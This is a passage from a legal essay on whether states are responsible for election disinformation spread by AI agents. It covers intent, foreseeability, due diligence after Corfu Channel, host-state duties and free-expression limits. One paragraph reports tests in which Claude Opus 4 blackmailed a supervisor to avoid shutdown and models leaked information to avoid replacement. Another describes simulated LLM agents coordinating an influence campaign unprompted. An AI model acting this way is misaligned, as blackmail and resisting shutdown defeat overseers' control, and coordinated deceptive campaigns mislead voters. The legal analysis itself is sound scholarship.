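### Whether State A intended to coerce State B

Attribution makes the false dates State A's conduct, but State B still has to show a breach. Under the ILC Articles, whether a breach requires intent depends on the obligation. In his chapter of the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, Schmitt argues that the ban on intervention implicitly requires intent, because the intervening state must seek to deprive the other state of a choice.

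Schmitt argues that a system's autonomy does not by itself mean the state lacks intent, since people programmed the system and decided to use it. He treats unexpected effects differently. In his example, a state improves the security of a social media platform on its territory, which happens to protect the communications of insurgents fighting a foreign government. The state has helped the insurgents but has not intervened, because it did not mean to help them.

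This reasoning creates a problem for State B. Schmitt now says that disrupting voting machinery is coercive but that election disinformation is not necessarily so, because voters can still decide whom to vote for. State A intended the part of the campaign that voters were free to ignore, but did not intend, and had tried to prevent, the part that deprived them of their vote.

State B could answer that State A had a single aim, to change who governs, and that State A need not have chosen every method used to pursue it. State B could cite Nicaragua, where the ICJ left open whether the United States shared the contras' aim, but the Court did find that the United States intended to coerce Nicaragua. Intending to affect an election is different from intending to coerce, since a state broadcaster that openly supports a candidate also intends to affect the election.

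State B has a better argument under the rule of sovereignty. Schmitt says that this rule does not require intent, so even unforeseeable effects can breach it. Conducting elections is one of his standard examples of a function that belongs only to the state. In another of his examples, an autonomous system finds and disrupts the computers of a candidate's campaign. He considers this interference in the state's conduct of the election, whether or not the damage would be a breach in itself. Posts that impersonate election offices and announce a new polling day seem at least as close to the conduct of the election. A government that shares the British view of sovereignty would reject State B's claim. Slovenia's reference to an intention to cause harm could also help State A.

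State A might plead an honest mistake, since it reasonably believed the ban would bind every agent. Schmitt notes that in human rights law and the law of war such a mistake can sometimes excuse a state. He would not extend the excuse to sovereignty, because the victim would then bear the consequences of someone else's error. He adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the more logical it is for that state to carry the risk. Force majeure, the excuse for events beyond a state's control that make compliance impossible, would not help State A either. Gaeta thinks a state whose autonomous weapon hits the wrong target could not easily meet its strict conditions, and State A likewise chose to release the agents.

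### Judging by effects and foreseeability

Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in 2026 that AI makes intent a poor basis for judging cyber operations. It may be impossible to reconstruct why a model behaved as it did, so he would ask what the operation caused and whether the state could reasonably have foreseen it. Under his approach, a state that deploys an AI system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision would be responsible for harm arising from the system's predictable behaviour. He applies the same reasoning to known ways of manipulating models, such as corrupting their training data. Only an exceptional attack that the state could not reasonably have anticipated might break the chain of causation.

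The proposal would help State B, but Marques bases it on the law on the use of force, where governments and courts already compare an operation's scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. Intervention, however, is defined by coercion, which depends partly on method. If foreseeable effects were enough, State A's television channel would breach the rule against intervention whenever a broadcast predictably changed many votes. Foreseeability could therefore replace intent only if State B still had to show that the effect was coercive. State B could show this more easily for false polling dates than for opinions.

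The foreseeability standard could also protect State A. Marques refers to responsibility for "reasonably foreseeable consequences", while Schmitt would hold a state responsible under the sovereignty rule even for consequences it could not have foreseen. If courts adopted foreseeability for every rule, claims of intervention would become easier to prove and claims of sovereignty violations harder.

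Foreseeability can also be used more modestly, as evidence of intent. Gaeta observes that a person who attacks with an autonomous weapon that has already hit unintended targets might be found to have intended the result. She was discussing criminal law, but the inference is sensible for states too. If the agents had published false polling dates in an earlier election and State A released them again unchanged, a court would have good reason to doubt that State A wanted to prevent false dates from being published.

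### What a state could foresee

According to the Australian Army paper, the foreseeable effects of offensive cyber operations are generally known in advance. That is plausible for malware written to damage one facility, but less so for agents that talk to thousands of voters and adjust to their replies.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, the 2025 simulation of an influence operation, gives some idea of what agents do when nobody directs their steps. It compared three ways of organising the campaign's agents, from loosest to most structured. In the first, the agents merely had the same goal. In the second, they also knew which other agents shared it. In the third, they deliberated and voted on a common strategy.

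The campaign looked more coordinated as its organisation became tighter. Its agents interacted more with one another, repeated more similar messages, amplified posts closer together in time, and adopted hashtags faster and used them for longer. The agents coordinated almost as closely when they simply knew their teammates as when they voted, although no person had told them how to work together.

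A state that gives a group of agents a shared goal can therefore expect them to coordinate, and could hardly call it an accident if several hundred accounts repeated one another's claims. The experiment also weakens any argument that a campaign needs detailed orders to be a single operation. This could help State B under Article 8, because State A's short instruction to F may be the only one the campaign needed. But people set the goal in the simulation and decided what the agents knew about one another. The audience members were also language models, so the results do not show how human voters would react.

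The simulation tested coordination, and its main result does not show whether agents would break an express ban. The Just Security article cites more relevant evidence from Anthropic, which reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a supervisor in a test to avoid being shut down, and that several models resorted to blackmail or leaked information to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. A government that uses agents can therefore foresee that they may choose harmful methods. It is harder to say that the government could foresee false polling dates in particular, unless its own tests had produced something similar.

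The table shows how State A's knowledge might affect State B's claims, assuming that a ministry ran the agents, many people missed the vote, and courts extended Marques's approach to intervention. Marques has not proposed this extension.

| What State A knew | Intervention, if intent is required | Intervention, judged by foreseeable effects | Sovereignty, if it is a separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
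| Nothing to suggest that agents might break a ban | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Published research on agents choosing harmful methods | No | Arguable | Probably |
| Its own tests, in which these agents invented polling dates | Arguable | Probably | Probably |
| The false posts themselves, which it left online | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The records of State A's tests could decide the claim about intervention. An intent requirement would therefore give State A a reason not to test its agents, because a state that has seen no failures can more easily say that it intended none. Marques's approach removes much of that advantage by counting the lack of adequate testing against the state. State B would also have difficulty obtaining the test records, since they would probably be in State A's own files. It might be easier to prove that State A left the posts online, because State B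 could publicly notify State A as soon as it found them and record how long the cloned accounts stayed active afterwards.

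## From Corfu Channel to AI companies: the duty to stop campaigns run from a state's territory

In 2026 Anthropic exposed a French advertising agency and a Turkish technology company that had sold influence campaigns to clients nobody has identified. Until someone identifies them, Article 8 of the ILC Articles is of little use to the states the campaigns targeted. A targeted state can instead accuse the government of the country where the firm operates of knowing about the campaign and letting it continue. This is a breach only if that government had a duty to act. Courts usually judge such failures by a standard called due diligence, and the leading case, Corfu Channel, concerned naval mines.

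### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* struck another while towing it. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 mines from the same channel, which the navy had found clear in 1944 and 1945.

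Nobody could prove who had laid the mines in the Corfu Channel. In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, the International Court of Justice noted that Britain had accused Albania of laying them but had offered no evidence. Britain's main argument was that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto the ships, but the judges found his testimony insufficient for so grave a charge.

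Britain's last argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The Court refused to infer this merely from Albania's control of its own waters. But it held that a state cannot answer such a complaint simply by pleading ignorance, and may have to explain what inquiries it has made. Because Albania alone controlled the area, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

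The Court concluded from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albanian forces had watched the strait closely since May 1946, when they fired on two British cruisers. After the minesweeping, Albania protested to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. Experts sent to the coast by the Court estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours and must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. In a test on a moonless night, observers at a lookout point could see and hear a blacked-out motor ship.

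Albania therefore had to tell shipping about the minefield and warn the approaching warships. The Court based this duty on considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of ...". Even if the mines were laid only the night before, Albania had time to warn the warships, because its lookouts reported them almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody did. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, according to its summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

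The judgment is less conclusive about the duty than its fame suggests. Albania's lawyer had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn ships, so the Court did not have to answer arguments against the duty. Two of the Court's three grounds for the duty also concern danger to life and shipping, which a campaign of fake accounts does not pose.

The court also found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping for mines in November without Albania's consent. A government that broke into a foreign firm's servers to collect evidence would risk the same finding, at least if the court treated sovereignty as a binding rule for cyber operations.

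### A duty to prevent what others do

The International Court of Justice explained what due diligence involves in its 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment, which held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the killings at Srebrenica. It described the duty to prevent as an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state must use all means reasonably available to it in its circumstances but does not have to succeed. That duty came from the Genocide Convention, so the judgment does not show that states must also prevent covert propaganda.

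The International Court of Justice quoted this passage in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which is authoritative but not binding. The Court found that customary law requires every state to exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. States must pass and enforce suitable laws, assess risks and use readily available technology. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and wealthier states must do more.

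Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for emissions by private companies. The Court answered that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, even if the companies' conduct cannot be attributed to it. Schmid and Erceiş, who studied how governments discuss failures to stop malicious cyber operations, likewise write that international law already requires states to take measures against harm from private actors. The same reasoning would let a victim of the French agency complain about France without showing that France had ordered any posts. The Court also accepted that individually insignificant activities can together cause serious harm, which would help a state complaining of thousands of trivial posts.

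But the climate opinion rests on a rule about the environment, and no court has recognised a similar duty to prevent significant harm to another country's political debate. The environmental duty can apply to emissions that are lawful in themselves, whereas the Corfu Channel duty covers only acts contrary to another state's rights. The Court also set a strict standard because scientists had established the danger beyond dispute, and the evidence about online persuasion is much weaker.

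Lawyers disagree about how far to extend the opinion. The Lauterpacht Centre for International Law (2026) announced a lecture by Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's study of due diligence, on whether the Court's reasoning could support a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or whether the Court treated due diligence only as a standard attached to some other obligation. If it is only a standard, State B has to identify an obligation that State A, or the state hosting F's servers, failed to carry out with enough care.

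### Whether the duty binds states online

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A second report in 2021 added that states would take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop such acts. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that some governments regard the same duty as legally binding.

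As with sovereignty, State B's options depend on whether the duty to stop campaigns is law. If it is not, State B may not take countermeasures against a host state that ignores one.

The United Kingdom, the United States and Israel doubt that the duty is binding online. The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that states' description of it as a non-binding norm showed there was not yet enough practice to establish a customary rule specific to cyberspace. The United States said that year that it had not identified the practice and opinio juris needed for a general obligation. By contrast, France called the duty a customary obligation in 2019, and the Netherlands described it as an obligation in its own right. Germany, Estonia and Japan also apply it to cyber operations. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* finds that European and Chinese views on the duty differ.

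The main question is whether an old rule needs new evidence before it applies to a new technology. *Cyber due diligence in international law* (Dias and Coco, 2022), a report sponsored by the Japanese government, calls "cyberspace" a fallacy. On that approach, a computer in Istanbul is on Turkish territory like anything else there, so no separate rule is necessary. This is the more natural reading of the Corfu Channel principle, which the Court did not limit to the sea.

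Sceptics can reasonably reply that governments wanting a binding duty accepted "should" in 2015, and that some states would have objected to "must". The voluntary norm cannot abolish an existing legal duty, but it is poor evidence of one.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 sides with supporters of the duty. It would require a state to take all feasible measures to end a cyber operation from its territory that affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences for that state. It accepts that a state may be at fault if it should have known about the operation, but rejects any duty to take general preventive measures.

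The International Law Commission may eventually clarify the matter. According to its record, *Due diligence in international law* (2025), it took up the topic that year and appointed Ridings to report on it. Members debated her first report in July 2026. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, agreed with her in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* that it was too early to decide the duty's legal character. He asked for more work on private actors and on when a state "ought to have known" about a risk. He also warned that environmental rules might not transfer well to other fields, and noted that another body of lawyers had abandoned its study because it could not find a workable method for all fields.

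### When no state is behind the campaign

If F attacked the party in State B for its own reasons, it might commit crimes under State B's law, but it could not commit a prohibited intervention, because it is not a state. The UN norm refers to "internationally wrongful acts", so on a literal reading it would never require a host state to stop a purely private campaign. The 2021 report mentions non-state actors committing such acts, which suggests that the government experts wanted the norm to cover them, but it does not explain how a non-state actor could commit one.

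The Tallinn Manual proposes asking whether the operation would be unlawful if the host state had conducted it, and CCDCOE's online toolkit follows this test. For example, F, acting alone, might use servers in State C to send voters in State B the wrong polling date. If State C had sent those messages itself, most governments that have addressed the question would probably call it an unlawful intervention, so under this test State C must act once it knows. The test makes sense because State B suffers the same harm whoever sends the messages.

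UNIDIR cites the Tehran case as a precedent for holding a state responsible over private conduct. The International Court of Justice held that Iran knew of the danger to the United States embassy and could have acted, but failed to protect it from militants. However, treaties specifically required Iran to protect the embassy, and no treaty gives State B similar protection against false accounts.

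The hypothetical test does not lower the standard for coercion. If State C could lawfully run false personas that only voice opinions, it has no duty to stop F from doing so.

It is also unclear which facts the test changes. If the Turkish firm's client was Malaysian, a contest between Malaysian factions becomes foreign interference once we imagine Turkey in the firm's place with a political aim of its own. A host state would then have to police every consultant on its territory whom a foreign candidate hires. It seems more sensible to change only the operator's identity and keep the other facts, including who ordered the work and why.

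### F's servers in State C

Suppose F rents servers in State C, whose government has no part in the campaign, and F's agents are telling voters the wrong polling date. State B's investigators can trace the accounts only as far as those servers. If the duty is binding, State C's responsibility depends on four things.

The 2021 UN report expects a state to act only if it is aware of the wrongful act or has received notice of it in good faith. It does not require a state to monitor everything on its networks. Albanian lookouts could see ships from the shore, but officials in State C cannot see what runs on a rented server, so State B would find it harder than Britain did to prove that the other state knew. State B should therefore send State C a formal notice with the server addresses, the accounts and copies of the posts.

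The Dutch government considers the duty to apply only if the adverse consequences are sufficiently serious, though they need not include physical damage. Several thousand people missing a vote might qualify. A post that nobody read would not, although a notice sent early enough could still concern a serious risk.

The duty depends on a state's capacity to act, so a poor state with few investigators would not have to do as much as a rich one. State C can order a hosting company on its territory to preserve records or disconnect a server, if its law allows this. It cannot do the same to a server abroad that only receives copies. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in cyberspace* lists as unresolved what duties a state has when traffic only passes through it.

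Reasonable steps for State C could include contacting the hosting company, preserving the logs, questioning F and telling State B who was paying for the servers. If F moved its agents to another country that evening, State C would not be in breach merely because its efforts had failed. But a ministry that left the notice unanswered until after the election would resemble Albania, which gave no warning in the two hours before the explosion. As in 1946, a warning is often the easiest step. State C might need a court order to take the posts down, but it could tell State B immediately that they were false and where they came from.

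Timing matters more with AI agents because they can copy themselves to a new host much faster than an office of paid staff can move, so a government response that takes a week may come too late. The standard has to reflect this without requiring governments to act as quickly as software, which few could do with proper legal checks.

### Whether a company's report gives a government knowledge

Publishing a threat report, as Anthropic did, does not count as notice to a government, and a court could not assume that officials had read every such report an AI company issues. But the more specific the report and the wider the press coverage, the more easily a court could infer that the government knew. France would find it especially hard to deny knowing, because its state agency Viginum tracks foreign online interference.

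A government that reads Anthropic's report learns about fake newspapers and unknown clients, but not that anyone coerced a state.

I think such a report should normally require the government only to make inquiries, not to shut anything down. The climate opinion supports this, because it treats states as falling short of due diligence if they disregard plausible signs of a risk, even before scientists are certain. That rule belongs to environmental law, but the Corfu Channel judgment also shows that a state may have to explain what it did to find out. An inquiry would also demand little of the government, which would ask the firm who its clients were and could close the file if the answer was harmless.

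Victim states should send the host state a diplomatic note rather than rely on publication of the report. A note that attaches the report, identifies the affected election and asks for specific help makes it hard for the host to argue that it did not know about the campaign. The note should also include technical evidence, because the host may have no access to the AI company's records.

### The French and Turkish firms

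France accepts that the duty is binding, so the case of the French agency LKM Company is the better test of the duty's limits. Even if France had published the agency's articles on Congo and Rwanda, they would hardly have coerced either government. France therefore probably has no international duty to close the network of fake newspapers, though Rwanda could ask it to find out who paid. French consumer or media law might give France other reasons to act.

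The Turkish platform's case is closer to intervention, because a foreign government that used the platform's voter targeting and fake accounts to send false polling information would be near the clearest examples. But the falsehood Anthropic described was a dossier against one politician. Malaysia's government also might not complain, since some of the requested work would have benefited the sitting prime minister. If it did complain, Turkey might have to investigate, assuming it accepts the duty.

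Each government would be responsible only for its own failure to act, so the damages might be small. If France had ignored a notice for a month, the victim would have to show what harm prompt action would have prevented.

### The American facilitators

Some of the GRU's money went to American facilitators of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. A claimant would not need the hypothetical test in their case, because Russia is a state. The United States also plainly had knowledge, since its own Treasury had published the facts.

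The campaign the Treasury described was aimed at American voters, however, and the duty protects other states. The duty would become relevant if the same facilitators later supported Storm-1516's work against Germany. The American government knew from the date of the Treasury's announcement that people on its territory had been helping the Center. Sanctions already restricted Americans from doing business with the Center, which counts as a reasonable step. If the facilitators had carried on and the authorities had not tried to enforce the sanctions, Germany would have a plausible complaint. It would first have to link the facilitators to the campaign against Germany, which nobody has done publicly. The United States could also reply that it has never accepted a binding duty.

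### States where AI companies are based

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so victims may ask whether the United States must stop foreigners from using the companies' models for covert campaigns. An operator in Bangui who gets a script from an American company's model and broadcasts it locally is not obviously running a campaign "from" the United States. The model is more like a printing press than like the minefield in Corfu Channel. Agents that open accounts and publish posts from American servers would have a stronger connection to US territory.

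International law does not automatically attribute a private company's knowledge to the government, because the company is not a state organ. Congress could require AI companies to report influence operations to a regulator, so victims would hear about campaigns sooner. The regulator's files would also show what the government knew and when. If a state can be responsible only for campaigns it actually knew about, its government has a reason not to ask companies for this information. Oyarzábal's "ought to have known" standard would weaken that incentive.

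I doubt that a claimant could succeed today in arguing from the climate opinion that states must regulate AI companies as they regulate polluters. The UN experts expressly rejected a duty to monitor everything, and the opinion's strict standard depended on strong evidence of harm. A more limited duty is easier to defend. If State B gives the American government evidence that particular accounts are sending false polling dates, the government could pass it to the company and ask it to investigate. The company's own ban on the accounts may be enough, since the duty is to take reasonable steps and doesn't require officials to end the abuse themselves.

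The home state has much less power when a developer has published its model for anyone to download, because neither the government nor the developer can recall the copies. Banning accounts would not have affected the Center either, because it used a private server. In such cases, the state where the server is located can do more than the developer's home state.

### How free expression limits the response

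A duty to stop foreign campaigns can also become a pretext for censorship. Iran could call the exile opposition's accounts an attack on its political system and ask a European government to close them. The government could act against accounts that impersonated a real activist, but it could not silence exiles for criticising Iran. Human rights treaties protect that speech and are also international law, so a measure that violates those treaties is not a reasonable step.

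The European Court of Human Rights discussed these limits in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025). Its examples concern measures a government takes at home, but the same rights restrict what a European host can do for another state. The table combines the judgment with De Naeyer's commentary *The Bradshaw Show* (2026), which discusses how various measures affect speech.

| Measure | Effect on free expression |
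|---|---|
| Warn the target state | Very little, if officials protect personal data |
| Remove accounts of invented people | Usually small, because no genuine user is speaking |
| Make online political advertisements name their promoter | Usually modest, though covert operators will ignore the rule |
| Remove posts that real people have shared | Serious without reasons and a right of appeal |
| Block whole websites | Serious; the Council of Europe's assembly would reserve it for the worst cases |
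| Ban false information in general terms | Very serious, because officials could use the ban against critics |

The most effective measures against F are among the least troubling. Its accounts belong to nobody in State B, so closing them does not restrict any citizen's speech there. Once real voters repeat what the accounts wrote, State B and State C have to treat the repetition as the voters' own speech, which gives governments another reason to act early.

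Governments also need to be careful with labelling rules. The European Court of Human Rights has held that Russia's "foreign agents" law violated the freedoms of expression and association because it was arbitrary and discouraged independent groups. Requiring a fake newspaper to name its paying client is different, but a government could easily stretch such a rule to cover a charity with a foreign grant.

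### Bradshaw and a state's duty to its own voters

Bradshaw was about a state's duty to its own electorate, which is separate from the duty a host state owes a foreign government. Three British members of parliament complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government had refused to order an independent investigation into Russian interference, relying on the right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the journal article *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR*, Bradshaw was the first case in which the Court recognised that disinformation and foreign manipulation engage that right.

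The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may have to take protective measures if there is a real risk that foreign interference will destroy the essence of voters' free choice. It found no separate duty to investigate every credible allegation, unlike the duty to investigate a suspicious death. But a flagrant failure to investigate could breach the right to free elections if it left the government unable to protect voters.

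The judges unanimously found no violation. Britain's first response had shortcomings, but two parliamentary committees had investigated, and parliament had then passed three relevant laws, one of which created an offence of foreign interference. The Court gave states wide discretion over how to respond because governments agree that the threat is serious but disagree about what to do. De Naeyer reports that the Court later refused to refer the case to its Grand Chamber, so the judgment is final.

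The Court also accepted that the effect of influence campaigns on voters is hard to measure, but it didn't think governments had to wait for proof. This standard is more lenient than Germany's approach to intervention, which requires an actual disturbance. The difference is justified because a government that protects its own voters with proportionate measures is not accusing another state of anything.

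The right covers only elections to a legislature, so the Court had rejected Georgescu's complaint about Romania's annulled presidential vote. The judgment also quotes advice that the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional experts, gave after that annulment, that courts should not cancel an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence. A government can use secret reports to alert platforms or start an inquiry, but it needs evidence that others can check before it annuls a result.

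State B's election is parliamentary, so its voters could rely on Bradshaw if State B is bound by the Convention's right to free elections. Their case would be weak if officials investigated F's accounts and published corrections, even if many voters still missed the vote. It would be much stronger if the government received the evidence and did nothing because the false dates were hurting its opponents. State C could not excuse its own inaction by pointing to State B's, but a court might ask how much of the harm a prompt correction by State B would have prevented.
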